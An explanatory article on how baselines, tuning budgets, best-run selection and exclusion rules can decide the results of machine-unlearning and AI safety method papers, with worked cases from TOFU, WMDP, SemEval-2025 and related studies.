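# Baselines and Exclusion Rules in AI Safety and Unlearning Papers

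## How baselines and exclusion rules can decide a result

In a method paper, researchers propose a new way of training or altering a model and report experiments meant to show that it works better than existing methods. A baseline is the other method, or the unmodified model, that they compare it with. Without a baseline, a score is hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of dangerous questions correctly after a safety method is applied. The drop is large if the model answered 65% correctly before, but trivial if it answered 32%. Even a large drop gives little reason to prefer the new method if an older, simpler one produces the same result.

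The comparison set is all the baselines, models, datasets and measures that a claim of superiority is based on. An exclusion rule removes some methods, runs, models, questions or outputs from the reported comparison.

Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* describes a typical paper in which researchers present a new method, test it on a few well-known datasets, and find that it beats everything published before. The implied claim covers every task of a certain type, every state-of-the-art method for those tasks, and every model the new method might produce from a different random start. The evidence is typically a few datasets, a few recent baselines and one training run, so the result depends heavily on who picked them and how.

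Trosten names eight questionable practices, including reporting a single score without a measure of uncertainty and cherry-picking "training runs, datasets, metrics, or baselines". Trosten read ten highly cited computer-vision papers and found that none reported measures of uncertainty, though this is a small sample judged by one reader. Trosten did not try to count cherry-picking, because it happens before publication and leaves little trace in the paper. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) gives a longer list of such practices.

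### Unlearning in brief

Many disputes about baselines in AI safety concern machine unlearning, the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data or knowledge, without full retraining. The forget set is the data whose influence should go. The retain set is the data on which the model should still do well, and utility is how well it still performs on whatever it was not meant to forget. The standard of success is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that retraining would be the best method in principle but usually costs too much.

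In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test small enough to make training the reference model practical. They invented 200 authors, wrote twenty question-and-answer pairs about each with the help of GPT-4, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is to make a model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model can have learned about them only from the fine-tuning, so the reference is a model fine-tuned on just the remaining authors.

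Four methods come up often. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the model so that it does worse on the forget set, and it does nothing to protect performance on other data. Its updates do not weaken once the model has forgotten, and Zhang and colleagues found that utility soon fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Gradient difference (GradDiff, GADiff or GD in many papers) adds ordinary training on the retain set to counter this damage.

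NPO, or negative preference optimization, is Zhang and colleagues' own remedy. For each text to be forgotten, it multiplies the gradient ascent update by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. Here $r$ is the probability the model now gives the text divided by the probability it gave at the start, and $\beta$ is a constant the researcher sets. The weight begins at 1 and approaches 0 as the text becomes unlikely. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal activations instead. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains that RMU pushes the activations on forget data toward a random vector and keeps those on retain data close to the original model's.

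All of these methods have to make a model forget some things while preserving others, and the two goals compete. According to *UnlearningSoup* (2026), this conflict makes unlearning very sensitive to its settings, and repeated tuning accounts for much of the effort of using it in practice.

### Four choices behind a results table

Researchers decide which baselines to include, how much to tune each one, which run or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in training) to report, and what to leave out. Any of these choices can change which method wins.

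A paper can show that a new method beats only the baselines it was tested against, and those may leave out a strong older method. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared several variants of the generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, and found no evidence that any of them consistently beat an early version. Testing a new variant only against other recent ones would not have revealed this. Comparisons are often incomplete for practical reasons. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared code library for unlearning experiments, notes that researchers usually evaluate a new unlearning method on a single benchmark because adapting the code to others takes so much work. RMU, for instance, was at first implemented only for one benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

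Tuning means searching for good settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. The tuning budget is the number of settings tried or the computing time used in this search. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) applied the same automatic tuner to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, and two newer designs that had outperformed it in published results. In one case, the tuner ran about 1,500 trials.

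Melis and colleagues compared models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a standard small corpus, the published figures had been 69.0 for an LSTM with 28 million parameters and 65.4 for a recurrent highway network, one of the newer designs, with 24 million. When they tuned both models at 24 million parameters, the highway network reached 62.2 and the LSTM 58.3. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network had less left to gain because its inventors had already tuned it well. They call such tuning nearly unavoidable while developing a model.

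The same thing has happened recently with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, an efficient way to fine-tune a large model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 presented results under one fixed learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine of the improved versions separately. The best scores of all ten were within 1–2% of each other, and on one small model the highest and lowest differed by 0.84 percentage points.

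Lee and colleagues also explain why using the same learning rate for every method makes a comparison misleading. The best rate tends to be lower where the loss surface curves more sharply, and some LoRA variants start training where the curvature is sharper. One of them, PiSSA, did best at about a tenth of plain LoRA's best rate. Giving every method the same settings is therefore unfair, because the settings will suit one method better than another. Maini and colleagues used one learning rate and five passes over the forget set for all four of their unlearning baselines.

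Tuning the baseline can shrink a new method's advantage without eliminating it. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested algorithms whose inventors had mostly claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best of them still trained models with 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast.

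When methods are compared can also affect their ranking. Wen and colleagues saw the curves of different algorithms cross late in training, sometimes more than once, so comparing checkpoints halfway through could rank the algorithms in the wrong order. Unlearning has a similar problem because forgetting and utility change at different speeds. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported each method at the epoch (one pass through the data) where it came closest to the retrained reference on the forget set. The paper stated this rule openly and applied it to every method. But a method that forgets best late in its run, after its utility has dropped, may look worse under such a rule than it would have a little earlier.

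Leaving out a measure can change which method ranks first. Dorna and colleagues scored eight unlearning methods for forgetting, utility and privacy (how closely a model resembles the retrained reference under attacks that try to detect the forgotten data). They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. Gradient difference came last, with 0.009 out of 1. It had forgotten so aggressively that its behaviour no longer resembled the reference's, and its privacy score was close to zero. When they combined only forgetting and utility, gradient difference came first with 0.87, and the previous winner fell to sixth. They printed both rankings, so readers can see how much the result depends on including privacy.

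### The best of 20 runs

The effect of choosing which run to report is the easiest of these effects to calculate. Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, each scoring 70 points on average. Scores vary with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The researchers train the new method 20 times while developing it and report the best run, but they train the baseline once.

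The baseline's expected score is 70. The expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87. Multiplied by the standard deviation of 1.5 points, that adds 2.8, so the new method's expected score in the paper is 72.8. The new method would appear to win 20 times out of 21, because the baseline's single run is one of 21 interchangeable draws and has a 1 in 21 chance of being the highest.

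| Score reported for the new method | Score reported for the baseline | Expected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | One run | 0 |
| Best of 5 | One run | 1.7 |
| Best of 20 | One run | 2.8 |
| Best of 100 | One run | 3.8 |
| Best of 20 | Best of 20 | 0 |

The result in the last row depends on both methods varying equally. If the new method's standard deviation were 3 points instead of 1.5, reporting the best of 20 runs for each would still favour it by 2.8 points, because the best run tends to be further above the average when results vary more.

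For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered the same checkpoint twice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by letting users vote between two anonymous answers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margin of error was around 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the difference, but a company free to publish only the better score would have moved up four places without improving its model.

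A separate validation set removes the bias. Before training, the researchers set aside a second batch of questions. They pick the best of the 20 runs on that batch and report its score on the test questions. If all 20 runs are equally good and the scatter of 1.5 points comes from luck with particular questions, luck on the validation questions does not carry over to the test questions, and the expected test score is 70 again.

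Some of the scatter may, however, reflect real differences in quality between models trained with different seeds. If these differences account for half of the variance, the chosen run will score about 1.4 points above average on the test set. That score is a fair estimate of how good the one checkpoint is, but the 1.4-point gain is not evidence for the method, because the new method had 20 seeds to choose from and the baseline had one. The researchers can fix this by giving both methods the same number of runs, or by retraining the winning settings with new seeds and reporting the average.

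*On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) noted that the best result of a search usually owed something to a lucky seed. After 100 trials, the researchers therefore retrained the best settings seven times and reported the mean and standard deviation. Melis and colleagues measured the effect of this luck. On validation data, the results their tuner picked were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns.

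In unlearning, the forget set is both the data to erase and the data to test on, so Dorna and colleagues consider it legitimate to tune on it. They kept the privacy scores out of tuning because these require a retrained reference model, which a real developer would not have. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tuned each method on a cheap stand-in score and saved the full evaluation for the end, because one final pass cost about $180 in fees for the language model that judged the answers. A stand-in score gives some of the protection of a validation set, but only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the final measure.

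### When researchers decide what to leave out

Every study leaves something out. For a reader, what matters is when the researchers made the decision and whether they disclosed it.

Results cannot influence a rule that was fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues, for example, explain why they did not test some versions of LoRA. They excluded VeRA because it trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, which makes a direct comparison awkward, and two others because their extra settings would have enlarged the search. Neither reason depends on how well those versions perform. But a reader can be sure that a rule came first only if the study was preregistered, meaning that its design was publicly recorded and dated before the results existed.

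A post hoc rule is one that researchers adopt after seeing the results it affects. If they disclose it, readers can allow for it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge and a new unlearning method. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would give 25%), while the best of three baselines cut it to 45.2%. The researchers then applied their method to a 34-billion-parameter model but did not run the baselines on it, because the baselines had done poorly on the smaller model.

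The baselines were openly left out of the larger-model test, and the reason is sensible, since large models are expensive to run. Nobody had seen the baselines' scores on that model, so the omission did not hide an unwelcome result. Still, the fall from 76.3% to 30.9% on the larger model shows only that the method works there, not that it beats the baselines. The baselines might have done better with other settings, and Wen and colleagues' results show that a lead on a small model can change with size.

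Readers cannot correct for a post hoc rule that was never disclosed. According to Singh and colleagues, Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Someone reading the public ranking could not tell whether a score was the best of 27 or the result of a single attempt. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, yet the team suggests that some of the problems grew gradually out of design choices and concessions to large companies. Researchers can leave choices undisclosed just as easily in ordinary work, when they discard failed runs as debugging, lack the space to report a rule, or inherit a filter from somebody else's code.

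A post hoc rule can also be the right one, because some faults show up only in the results. A run may crash, or a bug may turn out to have affected only one method. The measure can also fail. A model that writes gibberish reveals nothing about the forget set, so it gets a perfect score on a test that checks only for leaked knowledge. Researchers who notice this should not keep the score in the table just because they had planned to, and some drop gradient ascent from their comparisons because it can produce such models.

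Researchers can find a plausible reason to drop almost any inconvenient result. An exclusion rule deserves more trust if the reason for it would hold whichever method it helped, and if the researchers also apply it to their own method. Ideally, they also report the results with and without the rule. Dorna and colleagues did this for one test in their study of how reliable measures of unlearning are. They dropped every model that had lost more than 20% of its utility, since nobody would use such a model in practice. One of their tests checks whether forgotten knowledge resurfaces when a model is compressed to 4-bit numbers. They repeated this test without the filter and reported that the measures then looked less reliable.

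## Gradient ascent: dropping a baseline because it breaks the model

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method, but it is awkward to compare with because it can get a perfect forgetting score by wrecking the model. Other methods can wreck a model too, including the one a paper proposes, so how researchers handle this problem affects more than the gradient ascent baseline.

### Why long training ruins the model

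Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and uses only the forget set $F$:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = -L_{\mathrm{CE}}(F;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

The ordinary loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1. The reversed loss is −4.6 when that probability is 1 in 100 and −13.8 when it is 1 in a million, and it keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero. No set of weights minimises it, so someone has to decide when to stop training.

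The updates also grow as gradient ascent proceeds. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$. This derivative shrinks in ordinary training, where $p$ rises toward 1, but grows in gradient ascent as $p$ falls toward 0, from 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. The updates to the logits are therefore largest for tokens that training has already suppressed, and the weight in NPO shrinks these updates toward zero.

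The damage spreads because the forget set shares much of its language with everything else. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set of TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, also occur in its retain set. In a run that the paper tracks step by step, gradient ascent drove the retain-set loss into the hundreds within roughly ten steps.

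Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set $R$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = -L_{\mathrm{CE}}(F;\theta) + \lambda L_{\mathrm{CE}}(R;\theta)$$

The second term counteracts the damage, but the sum can still fall without limit if the model keeps its retain loss finite while the probability of the forgotten answers goes to zero. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes that in long training the forget term grows large enough to overshadow the retain term. Gradient difference can therefore fail in the same way as gradient ascent, though it usually takes longer.

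### A panel of 14 methods without gradient ascent

Yin and colleagues study why unlearned models relearn so easily. They fine-tune each unlearned model on 20 examples from the forget set, then test how much of the rest the model recovers. They measure this with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. They compare 14 unlearning methods on Llama 3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

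Their explanation uses a quantity they call the margin, which is the log probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, measured at the point in an answer where the model is least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the margin stayed above that of the retrained reference, so the unlearned model still favored the correct answer more than a model that had never seen it. Their new method, Margin Calibration, briefly trains an already unlearned model further to push its margin below the reference's.

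Gradient ascent is not among the 14. The main text refers readers to an appendix, where Yin and colleagues call it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". They argue that its loss has no lower bound and nothing to counterbalance forgetting, so training never converges. When they ran it, the margin fell toward minus infinity, the model produced noise, and its utility was 0.000.

The paper reports one gradient ascent result, in a table of variants of its own method. After the relearning attack, the gradient ascent model scored 0.040, against an average of 0.184 for Margin Calibration (lower is better). The first figure comes from one starting model and the second from five, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the omitted baseline did better than the new method on the paper's main measure. This is weak evidence for gradient ascent, since a model that writes noise is bound to score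 low. But a table that included gradient ascent and ranked methods on relearning alone would have looked odd. The count of 41 in 42 would also have changed. The gradient ascent model ended far below the reference, and if the same had happened at all three sizes, the count would have been 41 in 45.

The difficulty is that gradient ascent was not the only case with no utility left.

| Model | Utility | What happened to it |
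|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 1B | 0.000 | Left out of the panel |
| Gradient difference, 8B | 0.001 | Kept, and named as the one exception in 42 |
| PDU (a relative of gradient difference), 1B | 0.000 | Kept |
| RMU followed by Margin Calibration, 1B | 0.000 | Counted as a win for Margin Calibration |

Yin and colleagues describe gradient difference on the 8B model as degenerate in the same sense as gradient ascent, but they kept it. This added one of only six utility wins in 84 comparisons, because Margin Calibration raised its utility from 0.001 to 0.123. That count excludes the main 1B comparison, where Margin Calibration raised utility for only one of the 14 methods, PDU, which had started from 0.000.

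The theoretical reason only partly justifies treating the two methods differently. Yin and colleagues argue that the retain term holds gradient difference at a point where training settles. But they acknowledge that they cannot derive this for gradient difference, whose push to forget does not fade, so they assume it, and the assumption failed on the 8B model.

A better argument for treating gradient ascent and gradient difference differently is that gradient difference worked on the smaller models, with a utility of 0.470 on the 1B model and 0.315 on the 3B model. Dropping only its 8B result would have hidden a failure and turned 41 out of 42 into 41 out of 41. Yin and colleagues kept that result and said what was wrong with it, which is more useful to a reader. Gradient ascent, by their account, fails at every size because its loss is flawed.

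That account assumes nobody stops the training early. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, ran gradient ascent and NPO at four training lengths on a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They wanted to know whether forgotten text survives in the reasoning after it has gone from the answers. At the shortest length, gradient ascent left about 87% of the text recoverable in both places, much like NPO. At the three longer lengths, the first of which was four times the shortest, it left nothing in either place. They reported these results and then set gradient ascent aside as uninformative, because a model that has lost everything cannot show a gap between reasoning and answers. The exclusion does little to weaken their argument, since they were not claiming that a new method beats gradient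 ascent. A usable stopping point may lie between the two shortest lengths, where they did not test.

The empirical reason for dropping gradient ascent, a utility of 0.000, also applies to at least five of the TOFU models that Margin Calibration produced. Each of these models still counts as a win on forgetting and on resistance to relearning. Two of the five recovered nothing after the attack, scoring 0.000, but we would expect that score from a broken model as well as from a robust one.

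Models with a printed utility of 0.000 may be broken to quite different degrees, because utility on TOFU is the harmonic mean of nine measures. A model that scores 0.8 on eight of them and 0.0001 on the ninth gets 0.0009 overall. Gradient ascent is the only method for which Yin and colleagues report that the model writes noise. They name lost utility as the main drawback of their own method, and report that utility falls from 0.27 to 0.11 on average when the same evaluator scores both sides.

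So the exclusion is sound for the theorem, which describes points where training settles, because gradient ascent has none. For the results tables, it would have been simpler to list gradient ascent with its utility, or to set a minimum utility for every model, including those that Margin Calibration produced.

### A minimum utility for every entry

The organisers of an unlearning competition chose the second option. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how 24 teams submitted code to make two models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, forget three kinds of document: invented short stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The organisers ran the code on documents the teams had not seen.

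The final score was the average of three numbers. The first combined twelve tests of whether the model had forgotten the forget set and remembered the retain set. The second measured how close a privacy attack came to random guessing when it tried to tell whether the model had trained on a document. The third measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

To appear on the awards leaderboard, 7B entries also needed an MMLU accuracy above 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's 0.494. The organisers wanted to exclude trivial solutions that score well despite destroying the model, and gave gradient ascent as an example. They set no threshold for the 1B model, whose MMLU accuracy was already close to random guessing.

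Ramakrishna and colleagues call the threshold "pre-defined" but don't say when they announced it. They released the public data in September 2024. There is indirect evidence that teams knew the threshold before the evaluation. Most entries landed above it, which the organisers attribute to teams deliberately stopping before their models fell below it. If so, the rule had the advantage of being known in advance, but it also gave teams a reason to sacrifice as much utility as it allowed.

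The threshold made the team AILS-NTUA the winner on the 7B model, with a score of 0.706. Another team, SHA256, scored 0.711, but the organisers disqualified it because its MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.275, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

SHA256's model was not broken in the way the rule was meant to catch. It scored 0.964 on the twelve combined tests, half of which check memory of the retain set. The organisers combined them with a harmonic mean, so the model must have scored at least 0.69 on every test. It still remembered the documents it was supposed to keep, but it had lost general knowledge, which its version of gradient difference did not protect because none of that knowledge was in the retain set. The disqualification still seems right, since few people would want a model that had lost nearly all its measurable ability on a general exam.

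The exact threshold also mattered little. SHA256's model kept 56% of the original accuracy and AILS-NTUA's kept 90%, so any requirement between those two would have produced the same winner. Choosing 75% rather than 70% or 80% therefore gave AILS-NTUA no advantage.

Some comparisons are closer. Suppose method A scores 30 on forgetting (lower is better) with a utility of 52, and method B scores 25 with a utility of 49. If the minimum utility is 50, B is excluded and A wins. If it is 48, both qualify and B wins. Both thresholds are plausible, so someone who has already seen the scores can choose the winner by choosing the threshold.

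Even when the threshold is fixed in advance, the result can depend on the random seed. If utility varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, B will pass a threshold of 50 in about one run out of four, and A will fail it in about one out of eleven. Researchers can average over several seeds before applying the threshold and report both scores for every method, even those that fail. Readers can then see that B wins at any threshold below 49 and A wins between 49 and 52.

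The choice of utility measure can matter more than the threshold. On TOFU's own measure, only two of the 14 models from Margin Calibration would have passed if Yin and colleagues had required 75% of the average utility of their 14 unlearned 1B models before the extra training. On MMLU, which the SemEval organisers used, 11 of the 14 stayed within 0.03 of their starting accuracy at both 3B and 8B, so most of those would probably have passed. Yin and colleagues conclude that the loss is confined to the TOFU benchmark. Another reading is that Margin Calibration damages knowledge close to the forget set and spares the rest, the reverse of what happened to SHA256's model. A comparison that sets a threshold on only one of the two measures will miss one kind of damage.

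The rule also needs to specify the evaluation software. Yin and colleagues scored the same 14 models with two programs and got an average utility of 0.44 from one and 0.27 from the other. A minimum of 0.35 would be below the average under the first program and above it under the second.

All these rules remove or keep whole models. Studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, often remove individual answers instead.

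### Choosing the best run after the evaluation

Even with a threshold for which models count, researchers must still choose which run represents each method. This choice matters a great deal for gradient ascent, because the result depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can make even plain gradient ascent look successful by trying many settings and then picking the best run for each forget set.

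Their main experiment used ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. They tested gradient ascent alone and a version that follows it with ordinary training on the retain set in every epoch. For each setting, they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 models retrained without the forget set. For each image, they calculated the margin by which each model scored the correct label above the others, then measured how far the distribution of margins among the unlearned models differed from the distribution among the retrained ones. Zero means the two are indistinguishable. They reported the 95th percentile over the images in a set, so a method could not do well by handling most images and failing on a few.

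Most runs either did almost nothing or broke the model. The results depended on which images the model had to forget. For the images with the most influence on the classifier, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For randomly chosen images, some gradient ascent runs came closer to the retrained models on the forget set but seriously damaged performance on other data. For one other set, some runs of the version with retain training worked without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter of the compute of full retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

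Mavrothalassitis and colleagues then tried to make the classifier forget only ten random images, and some runs of gradient ascent did seem to succeed. To find such a run in practice, though, someone would need to know the right learning rate and when to stop, and they knew both only because they had already measured the distance to the retrained models. They write that with a small enough forget set and enough settings, researchers could trick themselves into "a false sense of unlearning". They ask researchers to fix a selection rule before using the method, or at least to use a rule that does not depend on the final measure.

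The best stopping point for one forget set may be wrong for another. Repeating a run with a new seed would show whether the result was lucky, but it would not help a user who has a new forget set and no retrained models to compare with. The test of a method should therefore include its stopping rule.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also explain why pushing hard on the forget set can be the wrong aim to begin with. To a retrained model, randomly chosen forgotten images are just images it has never seen, so it should do about as well on them as on the test set. They prove that the chance of the two accuracies differing by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$, where $|F|$ is the size of the forget set. For 1,000 images and a gap of five percentage points, that is 1.3%. If the retrained model gets 90% of test images right, it will almost certainly get between 85% and 95% of the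 forgotten ones right as well. A method that drives accuracy on them toward zero is moving away from the standard it is supposed to meet. (For ten images the formula gives more than 1, so it rules nothing out.)

The argument applies only partly to language models. Although a classifier can recognise a cat it has never seen, a language model cannot work out where an invented author was born. On TOFU, the retrained reference does badly on the forget set, so lowering the model's score there at least moves it in the right direction. The warning about choosing runs afterwards applies to both classifiers and language models.

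### Mixing the weights until retention is equal

Wang and colleagues propose a way to compare methods without excluding any of them, called unlearning with control. They first weaken the unlearning in each model until all the models retain about the same amount of what they were meant to keep, and then compare how much each has forgotten.

They measure both with extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens,

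$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\min\{k : f([x, y^{\le k}];\theta) = y^{>k}\}$$

where $y^{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the answer, $y^{>k}$ is the remainder, and $f$ is what the model writes when it always picks the likeliest next token. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model needs the first five, the extraction strength is 0.75. If it needs no help the score is 1, and if it never completes the answer by itself the score is 0. A good unlearned model scores low on the forget set and high on other data.

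They chose extraction strength after testing five candidate measures under four kinds of attack, such as prompts designed to get around a refusal and brief retraining on the forgotten data. Overall, its scores before an attack most reliably predicted its scores afterwards. Extraction strength does not solve the problem of broken models by itself, so the mixing step addresses that.

If $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the set of weights before unlearning and $\theta$ the set after it, the mixed model has the weights

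$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fully unlearned one. For each method, Wang and colleagues look for the largest $\alpha$ at which the model keeps at least a fraction $\tau$ of its original extraction strength on data outside the forget set. They set $\tau$ to 0.95 for a small model, Phi-1.5, and to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. This adjustment can change the results considerably, as it does when Llama-2-7B has to forget 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU.

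| Model | Extraction strength on other data (higher is better) | Extraction strength on the forget set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.774 |
| Gradient ascent, unmixed | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO, unmixed | 0.499 | 0.089 |
| Gradient ascent, mixed | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| NPO, mixed | 0.721 | 0.110 |

Without mixing, gradient ascent forgets more but NPO retains more, so neither is clearly better. After mixing, gradient ascent has forgotten almost nothing, because repairing its damage takes so much of the original model, while NPO still has most of its effect. Wang and colleagues use this kind of comparison to illustrate how the procedure shows NPO to be better overall.

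The full results from Wang and colleagues are more mixed. Across two models and three forget-set sizes, gradient ascent and NPO each had the lower score on the original questions in three of the six cases. On rephrased questions, NPO did better in five of the six. The researchers suggest that gradient ascent overfits to the exact wording, which fits this pattern. Excluding gradient ascent in advance would have hidden the cases where it does well.

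Wang and colleagues tested two forms of gradient ascent with a retain term, gradient difference and KL, the second of which penalises changes in the model's predictions on retain data. They tuned the weight on the retain term for both, as they did for NPO. More surprisingly, on Llama-2-7B one of these two older methods had the best score on the original questions at every size of forget set (lower is better). At 1%, gradient difference scored 0.029 against NPO's 0.254; at 5%, KL scored 0.095 against 0.110; and at 10%, gradient difference scored 0.098 against 0.370. RMU, another newer method, did worse than NPO. On Phi-1.5 the older methods did not have this advantage. The results do not show that the older methods are better in general, but tuned versions can match or beat newer ones, so leaving out the whole family because plain gradient ascent breaks the model would discard serious competitors.

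Wang and colleagues limited the kind of selection that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues object to by using one retain weight per method for both models and all three sizes. Their appendix shows how choosing weights case by case could have changed the results. For Llama-2-7B at 5%, KL scores 0.095 and NPO 0.110 with the fixed weights, so KL wins because lower is better. With the best weights for this case alone, KL would still have scored 0.095, but NPO would have won easily with 0.044.

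The mixing step assumes that retention and forgetting change smoothly with $\alpha$, and mostly in one direction. Otherwise, the search may not find the largest acceptable value. This is not guaranteed, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a point halfway between two working models may not work. Wang and colleagues support the assumption with plots for two models and four methods, all at the 5% forget set. They also find mixing easier to control than retuning each method, because small changes in a method's settings can change its results sharply.

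A second assumption is that the choice of $\tau$ matters little, but the invented methods A and B show that it can change which method wins. Suppose the original model had a utility of 60 and a forgetting score of 80, and both scores change linearly as the weights are mixed. To bring utility up to 54, A needs an $\alpha$ of 0.75 and ends with a forgetting score of 42.5, while B needs 0.55 and ends at 50, so A wins with the lower score. If a utility of 49 is enough, neither needs any mixing, and B wins with a forgetting score of 25 against A's 30. The method that at first loses less utility for the same amount of forgetting may not be the one that can forget the most.

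Wang and colleagues state that the ranking of methods stays the same when $\tau$ changes, but their own figures for Llama-2-7B contradict this. At $\tau = 0.9$, gradient ascent scores 0.701 on the forget set and NPO scores 0.116, where lower is better. Gradient ascent does better at 0.6 (0.158 against 0.281) and at 0.4 (0.122 against 0.189). However, the two models had not retained the same amount at the lower settings. At 0.4, the target was about 0.33, and the gradient ascent model retained 0.346 while the NPO model retained 0.538. NPO may have looked worse there because its model had been weakened too little. In effect, $\tau$ is another utility threshold, so researchers should fix it in advance or report results for several values.

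Finally, the procedure treats equal retention on one measure as equal retention in general. Wang and colleagues measure retention on 400 TOFU questions that they kept out of the unlearning process. This is a fair check on knowledge of the other invented authors, but it might not reveal a loss like the one in SHA256's model, which still knew the retain documents but had lost general knowledge.

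## Unlearning benchmarks: how tuning changes which method wins

Utility thresholds and unlearning with control are ways to compare models after unlearning. How good those models are depends partly on the settings used to unlearn them. Researchers who run a benchmark, a standard test for comparing many methods, can search for good settings for each method separately, or save a great deal of work by using the same settings for every method.

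### One learning rate, two opposite results

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a case in which the shared setting determines which method wins. Their benchmark, GEMMU, is for models that take both images and text. The aim is to make a model forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits it learned about in its original training.

They ran RMU and KL minimization on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. KL minimization is the form of gradient ascent that penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set. When both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly won and KL minimization appeared not to work at all. When both used 0.00005, KL minimization won by a wide margin. Each comparison looks fair because it treats the two methods identically, but the conclusions are opposite.

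When Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method on this model, they chose 0.00005 for both, so the reversal does not show that the two methods need different rates. The lower rate was too low for KL minimization to have any effect, while RMU already had some effect at that rate.

Benchmarks often run every method with the same settings. Chew and colleagues classify eight earlier benchmarks for models of this kind, using the released code where a paper did not report its settings. Their table lists five that used the same settings for every method and two that tuned each method separately, and has no entry for the eighth. It lists PEBench as tuned separately, but their introduction cites PEBench as an example of identical settings. If the introduction is right, six of the eight used the same settings for every method.

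### Nine methods, tuned separately

GEMMU covers 139 concepts. For each one, Chew and colleagues use five photographs for unlearning and keep ten others for testing. They ask multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, and put each kind in two forms: with a photograph, or in text that names the concept. This gives six results on a scale from 0 to 100, which they average for the retain set and for the forget set. The score is the difference:

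$$\text{score} = \text{retain average} - \text{forget average}$$

Gradient difference on LLaVA, for example, had a retain average of 62.6 and a forget average of 1.7, so its score was 60.9.

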